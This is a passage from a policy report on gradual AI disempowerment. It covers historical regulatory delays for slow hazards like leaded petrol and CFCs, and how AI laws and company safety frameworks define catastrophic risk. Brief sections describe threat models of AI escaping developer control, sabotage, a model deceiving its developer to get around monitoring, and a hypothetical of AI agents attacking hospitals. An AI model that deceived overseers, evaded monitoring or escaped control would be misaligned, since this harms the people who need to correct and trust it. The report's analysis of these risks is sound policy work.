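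The paper still explains the neglect of slow harms better than the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from them does. If people stopped talking about AI takeovers, a gradual change in someone's judgment would be just as hard to photograph or to attribute to a company. Showing such a change would still require funded studies that follow people for years. However, the public already worries a good deal about some accumulating harms, such as job losses and misinformation, which weakens the paper's explanation. Perhaps people overlook a slow process only until it has produced enough visible victims.

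### How speed comes up in public debate

People arguing publicly about AI often treat slowness as a reason to relax. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to list the conclusions that guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast drew about AI risks between 2018 and March 2026, along with the premises behind them. Two people checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

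On existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair. About two thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or causes, and only 11 per cent concerned values. One comparison was between Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. One of their basic disagreements was whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements depended on it.

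Koçak and colleagues' list of common arguments gives a rough minimum for how many rely on assumptions about speed, though they don't count these assumptions as a separate category. The claim that technology outpaces human oversight appears in 11 pessimistic chains of reasoning, and the claim that there is no credible near-term route to superintelligence appears in 10 optimistic ones, around a tenth of the arguments on each side. The true proportion is probably higher, because an argument about a self-improving machine can rest on an unstated assumption about speed.

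These debates are mostly about how fast capability grows. LeCun's reassurance works as a response to fears of a sudden takeover, since decades of gradual progress would leave time for countermeasures, but it doesn't address the concern that people will lose influence during that calm period. If audiences come to assume that "gradual" means "manageable", they may dismiss gradual disempowerment before hearing the argument for it.

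There is little sign that talk of catastrophe displaced other topics on the podcast. It produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships, though some belong to more than one topic. This is one programme with many guests from the technology industry, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

### News coverage and polls

Mainstream news in autumn 2026 covered both kinds of danger, but not equally. In September, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), said that doomsday scenarios generally fall into two categories: a superintelligent AI that controls people, and misuse by a rogue state or other bad actors. Gradual disempowerment fits neither very well. The story also reported that two former Anthropic safety researchers thought existential threats were getting too little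 attention, the opposite of *Nature*'s complaint.

Later that month, CBS News' television segment *AI risks* (2026) asked whether AI would "really kill us all", with Kokotajlo and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the guests. About three weeks later, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced a mass audience to gradual disempowerment. It opened with the steady stream of new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and its summary quoted a researcher who called the danger "a civilization-scale problem".

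The full headline added that this scenario "may be the hardest to stop". An editor had made a slow danger newsworthy by presenting it as a kind of doom, which suggests that interest in dramatic scenarios can help draw attention to slow ones. Outside money may also have helped, since the reporter, Shaun Raviv, held a fellowship from a nonprofit that supports journalism about AI. One article can't show how often this happens, and readers probably had never heard of the scenario, as the headline implied.

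Polls could show whether such coverage changes what people fear, but only if they include the right questions. In an American survey of eight AI concerns, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that faked photos and audio in elections worried people most, with almost 40 per cent "extremely concerned" and another 18 per cent "very concerned". Robot care of the elderly, the item closest to a fear of dependence, ranked near the bottom, with fewer than 30 per cent in the two groups combined. People seem to have been more worried about AI that deceives them than about AI that takes over work they depend on, though some may have been thinking about the quality of the care rather than dependence on it.

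*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a more helpful design for this purpose. It asks separate groups of questions about loss of human control and the replacement of workers, so respondents can report fearing one without the other. But "loss of control" doesn't specify a speed, and a question about jobs may only measure fear of losing income.

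## What governments did about other slow dangers

People can worry about a danger for years before their government acts. Asbestos, leaded petrol, ozone depletion and climate change are slow-onset risks, whose harm builds up over years or decades with no single starting event. In each case, governments delayed acting after scientists or officials gave a credible warning. The length of these delays and the reasons for them are some of the best evidence on whether people would stop a slow AI catastrophe in time.

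Much of this history comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume collection of case studies (2001 and 2013). *Twelve late lessons*, a closing chapter of the first volume, explains that the editors asked every author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did. The table gives short answers for the four dangers.

| | First credible warning | Strong evidence | First lasting binding rule | Lag | Rule to end the use | State in 2026 |
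|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1930 | 1931, British limits on factory dust | 33 years | 1998, Britain (100 years after the warning) | Illegal in about 70 countries, but others still mine over a million tonnes a year |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1965 to 1979 | 1972, West German limit | 50 years | 1995, United States (73 years) | No country has sold it for cars since 2021, but the lead is still in the soil |
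| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1985 to 1988 | 1978, American ban on most aerosols; 1987, treaty | 4 years; 13 to the treaty | 1990, stronger treaty (16 years) | Ozone layer recovering, Antarctic hole likely to close in the 2060s |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1995 | 1990, Finnish carbon tax; 1997, treaty | 25 years; 32 to the treaty | None | About 1.4°C of warming, with emissions near their record high |

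The lag between warning and regulation depends greatly on which rule one counts. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the first volume describes an 1898 report by Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A government survey in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Parliament's rules followed within a year, but they covered dust in asbestos factories and left out the builders and shipyard workers who handled the finished product. According to *The Asbestos War*, a campaigners' history, world production kept growing until 1975, when it reached 5 million tons.

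Choosing the first warning also takes some judgment. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal would warm the Earth, but he expected the warming to be pleasant. The climate row therefore starts in 1965, when President Johnson's science advisers wrote that the change could be harmful.

### Why leaded petrol took fifty years

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from "knocking". According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted he had no experimental data.

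In October 1924, five workers at one plant that made the lead additive for petrol died within about a week, and another 35 fell seriously ill. Some had hallucinated, and newspapers printed pictures of men leaving in straitjackets. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. The Surgeon General called a conference the following May, at which the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public and the government recognised the danger. A committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban and urged the government to fund longer studies, but the government never did.

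The sudden deaths of a few workers led to a ban within weeks, but the slow poisoning of everyone else went on for half a century. Speed may not explain the whole difference, because the workers had also breathed far larger doses and nobody could doubt what had killed them.

The delay between exposure and illness made the early evidence look reassuring. One health official argued in 1925 that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings, which is a poor test for a metal that builds up in the body. The delay is even longer with asbestos, because mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to it, usually appears decades after exposure. *Mineral Dusts are Dangerous* (Slavin, 2006) cites an estimate of 90,000 British deaths from mesothelioma between 1968 and 2050, with 65,000 of them coming after 2001, when Britain had already decided to ban asbestos.

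The harm was also spread thinly over many people. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the chapter on lead, published a study of children's milk teeth that linked higher lead levels to a loss of about five IQ points. The lead industry called this small. No parent could notice five points in one child, let alone trace them to petrol. But if IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering a population's average to 95 raises the share of people below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent. The share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

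For 40 years the companies that sold the lead additive for gasoline paid for all the research on its health effects. Their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who never handled the additive and in villagers in a remote part of Mexico. He concluded that lead was natural and, at those levels, harmless. Clair Patterson, a geochemist measuring the age of the Earth, had to keep stray lead out of his rock samples and discovered that it was everywhere. By his measurements, modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people, since nobody alive had ever been unexposed. This differs from the usual shifting baseline, in which people forget what was once normal.

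Patterson published his work on lead in 1965 and soon lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Even after regulators accepted that lead was harmful, a government using a poor baseline could appear to act while doing nothing. In 1982 the British government set its "action level" for lead in blood so high that almost everyone was already below it.

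A substitute for lead existed all along. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on a blend containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel to other engineers. Four years later, with money invested in lead, he and his employer said no alternative was available. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that removing lead would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. An industry advertisement put the figure at a million.

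The American debate over leaded petrol finally shifted partly through luck. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. General Motors, which had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol. West Germany's 1972 limit on lead followed scientific advice, with little public pressure, which shows that a government could act without such luck.

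Needleman and Gee are not neutral historians. Industry had attacked Needleman personally over his findings, and other contributors to *Late lessons* also took part in the disputes they describe. Their judgments of people's motives deserve more caution than their reports of dates, funding and blood tests.

Climate change combines nearly all of these causes of delay. Its worst effects will fall on people who are young or not yet born, and no victim can trace the harm to a particular power station. Exxon's scientists forecast the warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Measurement was less of a problem, since scientists have tracked carbon dioxide continuously since 1958. The cost of substitutes was a much bigger problem, since solar power became cheap only in the 2010s, and fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's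 energy.

### The ozone treaty

Governments dealt with ozone depletion much faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Midgley had invented those too. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

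Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

In 1974 the idea that CFCs destroy ozone was a hypothesis based on laboratory chemistry, and nobody had measured any loss. The United States still banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when cheap alternatives were available and many customers had already stopped buying spray cans. Progress then stalled, while the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

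In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted this. The models left out reactions that turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. Farman's team could recognise the loss because the station had routinely measured ozone since 1957, so they had earlier readings for comparison.

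The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based foundation, has studied slow-developing catastrophic risks. *Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks* (Nursimulu, 2015) defines these as risks that are hard to detect at first but may lead to a sudden shift in how a system behaves. The ozone hole fits this definition quite well, as does Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. Leaded petrol doesn't, because more lead simply did more damage, without a sudden shift. Participants in a June 2013 IRGC workshop concluded that noise and complexity make the timing of such shifts hard to predict. If they are right, a government that waits for a reliable date before acting may not act until after the shift has happened.

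Governments agreed to limit CFCs before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. At the time, some scientists blamed chlorine for the hole, while others thought changes in winds or in the Sun's activity might explain it. No one had firmly established a loss of ozone outside Antarctica either. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates set the hole aside because nobody could explain it, and relied on global forecasts instead.

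The proof came that same month, when research aircraft flying over Antarctica found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, was highest. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs. A year later European ministers accepted the need for a complete phase-out. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman wrote that an end was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

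The treaty came thirteen years after the 1974 warning, so it wasn't the "immediate" global response that *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) calls it. Mégie (2006) emphasises how long international rules took to arrive. But governments did agree to the treaty before they had proof, and they almost never acted that early on asbestos or lead. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

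### A frightening picture or a cheap substitute?

One explanation for this success is that people could see the danger. Satellite maps from 1985 onwards showed a dark patch over Antarctica about as large as the United States, and "hole in the sky" was easier to grasp than a chemical reaction. The timing fits this explanation, since a treaty that governments signed in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, set no limits on CFCs, while the one they signed in 1987 did.

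The other explanation is that CFCs were unusually easy to give up. Fewer than 20 companies made most of the world's supply, so regulators knew whom to regulate. Most consumers would accept substitutes that worked. Spray cans could use other gases, and in 1986 DuPont said it could develop new coolants for refrigerators in about five years if the rules made it worthwhile.

Each explanation has a counterexample among the four cases. A vivid image wasn't necessary for the first rule, since the United States banned CFC spray cans seven years before anyone had a picture of the ozone hole. Nor was it enough for climate change, the hardest problem, where many frightening pictures of burning suburbs and collapsing glaciers have not led to a comparable treaty. Leaded petrol, like CFCs, had few producers and a known substitute, yet it stayed on sale for generations.

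The difference may be who would sell the substitute. Farmers and distillers could make alcohol, so the lead companies would have lost their business in a switch. The coolants that replaced CFCs were complicated chemicals, and CFC makers were best placed to make them. DuPont was involved in both cases. Needleman recalled a DuPont scientist telling him that the company wouldn't spend $100 million on a safer petrol additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. With CFCs, DuPont could replace one profitable product with another.

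The ozone hole probably affected when governments acted, and the substitute coolants probably affected how far they could go. Four cases are too few to confirm this, especially since the image of the hole and the substitutes appeared within about a year of each other.

### What politicians gain by acting early

Even a government that understands a slow danger may have little to gain from preventing it. Two studies of natural disasters quantify this.

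Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined 5,212 disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether television coverage made the American government more likely to send relief. A simple comparison can't show this, because severe disasters attract both coverage and aid. The researchers therefore looked at disasters that happened to compete for coverage with events unrelated to the victims' needs, such as the Olympic Games.

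A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the main American news programmes and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. For disasters that were only just newsworthy, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 points, but the margin of error was wide. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, since coverage would not have changed the decision for many of them.

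News networks covered slow disasters less often than sudden ones. They covered about 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. A food shortage had to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.

That ratio makes the gap in coverage sound more extreme than it is. In their estimates, a tenfold increase in deaths raises the chance of coverage by only about 10 percentage points, so even a moderate gap in coverage produces a huge ratio of deaths. A ratio of 38,920 is about 4.6 tenfold increases, or a gap of about 46 points. The data also included only 38 food shortages.

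Their figures on relief are less gloomy. The American government sent help in 30 per cent of droughts, 27 per cent of volcanic eruptions and 21 per cent of earthquakes. Droughts killed far more people on average, so the higher share doesn't prove that officials treated droughts fairly. But it shows that a slow disaster can get a response without much television coverage, perhaps because aid agencies have their own sources of information.

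More recent news coverage is also uneven, though speed explains only part of the difference. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles from 123 countries and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires attracted the most attention. Droughts and extreme temperatures attracted less, as one would expect if speed affects coverage, but so did floods, which can arrive in hours.

The other study, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in over 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters, almost 16 times the $195 million it spent preparing for them. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar of preparation prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 over all future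 years. They add that the next dollar might prevent less damage than the average one if officials had already chosen the best projects.

About $27,000 of disaster relief won the president's party one extra vote, while spending on preparation had no detectable effect on the vote. A president who cared only about re-election would therefore spend money on relief after a flood rather than on preparing for it.

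Healy and Malhotra's own results suggest an explanation other than short-sightedness. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. They gave no credit for relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, even though it also came after the disaster. So voters may prefer a payment they receive themselves to any shared benefit, whether it comes before or after a disaster.

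Voters may not be against prevention. In a later survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. People don't always vote the way they answer surveys, but the result suggests that politicians are missing support they could win by backing prevention. That matters for gradual disempowerment, because politicians could not hand out relief payments afterwards, and there might be no election in which voters could reward them.

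### How many warnings are false?

All four dangers in the table turned out to be real, which makes the people who ignored the warnings look foolish, but they did not know how things would turn out. Every case in the first volume of *Late lessons* was a missed warning, so readers might conclude that governments should act on every warning. The editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

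In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. For a case to count as a false alarm, a government had to have regulated the activity, and later evidence had to show with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return.

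About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest failed for other reasons, for instance because nobody had regulated anything.

The four false alarms are under 5 per cent of the 88 cases. Because the cases came from lists that critics had drawn up, this figure measures how often those critics were right by a strict standard, not the chance that a warning is false. Without the unsettled cases and those that failed for other reasons, the share is about 12 per cent. An article published by Cambridge Network objects to the definition because it counts a scare only if a government regulates. Hansen and Tickner exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no health agency restricted the vaccine, even though the claim was false and led British parents to refuse vaccination.

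Unsettled cases can also turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classed the health risks of mobile phones as unsettled, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer.

The largest gap in the evidence is the warnings that nobody has collected. Historians can find the 1922 letter about lead because lead proved harmful, but a similar letter about a harmless additive would probably have been forgotten. No one can work out from famous failures what share of credible warnings came true, because that requires a count of all the credible warnings from a given period.

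The swine flu case shows how fast a government can move. In January 1976 a new strain infected at least a dozen soldiers at an American army base, killing one. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and officials expected it to return the next winter. The government planned to spend $135 million on vaccine, and by the end of the year it had vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the officials who briefly considered this thought distribution would take too long.

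The same country took half a century to limit lead in petrol but organised this in less than a year. Its officials had a deadline and a recent pandemic to compare it with, neither of which they had for lead.

### Could people respond to AI in the same way?

Asbestos and lead harmed people without taking away their means of fighting back. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that the family of a British surgeon who had breathed asbestos in a hospital tunnel won £1.15 million in 2000. In the United States, a senator held hearings on lead, scientists used public money to study it, and an appeals court upheld limits on lead when the companies sued. Children lost IQ points, which is a serious harm, but adults kept their votes and jobs, and rising lead levels in the air did not make the senator, the scientists or the judges less able to act.

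A late response to lead exposure could still work. American children's average blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Those already harmed didn't recover, but children born later were much safer. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, workers would gain less by withholding their labour with each year of delay, and governments would have less reason to listen to them. After fifty years, there might be nobody able to carry out a response.

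This is a difference of degree. The lead companies did weaken people's ability to respond, by controlling the research for decades. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. But someone outside the companies' control still had an accurate instrument, and a senator was willing to listen to him. For AI, the equivalent would be people who measure how much influence humans still have and don't depend on AI companies for their data or their pay. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its own research Claude leads falls some way short of that independence, since it comes from the company itself and relies partly on Claude's ratings.

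AI could also move much faster than these hazards did. Critch described a version of gradual disempowerment in 2021. Counting from then, a response as quick as the ozone treaty would arrive in 2034, and one as slow as the first limit on leaded petrol would arrive in 2071. Critch puts most of his estimated risk between 2030 and 2040. In the earlier invented example of public resistance, people lost the ability to reverse the process after about 14.5 years. The 13-year lag for ozone would just fit within that time, but the lags for asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change, all 25 years or more, would be far too long.

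History may make this problem look worse than it is, because governments don't always need decades. The vaccination campaign took months, and AI might help people gather evidence and draft rules more quickly. Yet according to the European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the second volume of *Late lessons* describes a world that had become "faster in terms of technology adoption but slower in terms of policy action" since 2001. And officials moved quickly in 1976 because they expected a sudden disaster by winter, a deadline that a slow loss of influence would not give them.

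AI resembles CFCs in that only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer firms for advanced chips, so a government would know where to start. But AI is harder to replace. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell its customers another coolant, while a company that had replaced its staff with AI would have to go back to slower and more expensive people, and its competitors might not. In that respect AI is more like fossil fuels, which nearly every business uses and no country wants to give up alone. The closest equivalent to DuPont's new coolants would be AI that keeps people in charge with almost no loss of speed or quality. If AI companies could make money by selling it, they would have a reason to support rules that required it.

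## How AI law and company safety rules treat sudden and slow harm

Some governments now require AI companies to look for catastrophic risks, and the American laws mostly describe a sudden disaster. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows in January 2027. Both apply to the companies that train the most powerful models, and under both, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm would come from "a single incident".

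Even without that phrase, these laws would not cover most of the changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues, because the laws also list what the AI has to do in the incident, and those changes involve nothing on the list.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets three conditions for a catastrophic risk:

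1. A model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
2. The harm would arise from a single incident.
3. In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

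The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

Neither law says how long an incident can last, and earlier versions were broader. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, a draft of SB 53 covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". New York's original act also set its threshold at 100 people. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a March 2026 amendment lowered the threshold to 50 but added the single-incident wording. The amendment also removed a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53 would give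 a court a fairly good reason not to treat ten years of small thefts as one incident.

The definition mainly determines which risks companies have to assess. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. About every three months, it must also send officials a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It doesn't have to assess slower harms, although other laws may still punish companies that cause them.

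Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most of these involve death or injury. The one type that doesn't require any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception could be an early sign of an abrupt takeover. Neither law requires a similar report when people slowly lose influence, for example when a hospital's doctors stop overruling its AI.

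New York could fill this gap more easily than California. Its new AI office can write rules and recommend any change to the act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models and names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or that the harm come from a single incident. Features such as speed,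 chain reactions and harm that is hard to reverse can help make a risk systemic, but none is required.

Signatories also have to look for other risks, drawing on examples that include public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. Gradual disempowerment could count as one of these other risks. The code also directs companies to consider current adoption rates and project them forward, which matters because people could lose influence as AI spreads, even if it gains no new capabilities.

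The code might not cover a gradual loss of human influence, for two reasons. First, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a loss of influence caused by cheap, slightly older models might not qualify. Second, "loss of control" in the code means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition might not cover a ministry that can shut down every AI system it uses but can't run the country without them.

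### What the companies watch for

Before governments regulated them, AI companies wrote safety frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says served as a foundation for all three laws. The frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that call for stronger precautions once a model has them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. It defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and sets no number or time limit. The sabotage threshold covers actions that irreversibly raise the chance of a global catastrophe later, but it would not cover a society handing power to AI without any sabotage. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage rules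 and its research on societal impacts.

OpenAI comes closest to an explicit test of speed. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A permanent loss of human influence would meet the last criterion even if it took forty years. It would more likely fail on measurability, because there is no agreed test for how much a model contributes to such a loss.

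The 2025 revision also stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI now handles mainly through its rules for users and models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks. Fortune (2025) found safety experts split, with some praising the clearer categories. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework, describing it as systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over their interactions with a model. The category remains in the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), alongside weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Of the company thresholds, this one best fits a slow harm, though it covers a model's effects on the people who talk to it, not the loss of their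 jobs to AI.

The companies do track the speed of their own progress. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automated research is a plausible cause. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate is just below that, though it covers only clearly defined tasks. OpenAI's most serious threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. There is no comparable measure of how quickly decisions are shifting from humans to AI.

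Even these thresholds don't guarantee that a company will stop. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to all the precautions it recommends, because if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Much the same competitive pressure drives gradual disempowerment.

### The same deaths in one night or over ten years

Suppose AI contributes to the deaths of about 3,650 hospital patients in one of three ways. Unsupervised AI agents could attack hospital computers and kill all of these patients in one night. The agents could also attack one hospital a day for ten years, killing one patient each time. Or hospitals could lawfully hand diagnosis to AI and doctors could lose the skill to catch its mistakes, leading to one extra death a day for ten years.

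The table gives a reading of whether each set of rules would make a developer treat the danger as catastrophic, severe or systemic.

| | One night of attacks | One attack a day | Lawful overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Yes | Probably not | No |
| EU code | Yes | Probably | Possibly, as a risk to public health |
| Anthropic | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Probably | No |
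| Google DeepMind | Yes | Probably | No |

Under California and New York law, the developer wouldn't have to assess the campaign in advance, because none of the daily attacks comes near 50 victims. It might still have to report the campaign, because a death caused by loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident even if only one person dies. If the agents had escaped control, officials could hear about them after the first attack. That rule wouldn't apply if a criminal had sent the agents.

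OpenAI and Google DeepMind test what a model can do before anyone is hurt. A model that can break into hospitals is dangerous however its users space out the attacks, so the speed of the harm makes little difference to these tests. Under Anthropic's rules, the size of the harm matters, and 3,650 deaths would probably be too few to destabilise the world.

Deleting "a single incident" from the American laws would change the middle column but not the last one, because trusting a bad diagnosis, as a doctor might, involves no weapon, crime or escape. The list of forbidden conduct does more to exclude gradual disempowerment than the wording about speed. The list also covers only part of accumulative risk. The collapse that Kasirzadeh imagines for 2040 begins with an AI-driven cyberattack, which a developer would have to consider, but nobody would have to assess the years of damage that made the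 attack so destructive. If an earthquake brought down the same weakened society instead, these laws wouldn't cover any part of the collapse.

### Rules that do address slow harm

Many other laws deal with slow harms one at a time. Most state AI laws focus on matters such as bias and discrimination (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). State laws also cover companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions (ZwillGen, 2025).

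- **Manipulation.** The EU's AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Its preamble says this includes harm that accumulates over time.
- **Companion chatbots.** California and New York require companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human.
- **Human review.** Since 2018 Europeans have had a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. The AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.
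- **Labour monitoring.** Since 2025 New York has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses effects on labour markets and human autonomy as systemic risks. There is some early evidence on autonomy. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall. The International AI Safety Report can draw attention to such findings, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on them.

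Most of these rules protect one person at a time. A bank could give every rejected borrower a human review for ten years while the share of AI decisions its reviewers overturned fell from 10 per cent to almost none. Each borrower would have received the review the law required, but nobody would have a duty to notice that the reviews rarely changed a decision any more.

### How events change policy

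The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) partly explains why lawmakers concentrate on incidents. Kingdon argued that a government acts when officials recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called this a "policy window", and it often closes quickly. A disaster can open one by making a problem hard to ignore.

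Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. One example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the spill, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill gave supporters of existing proposals a chance to get them passed. If nobody has drafted a rule for a slow danger, such a chance may come and go without one being adopted.

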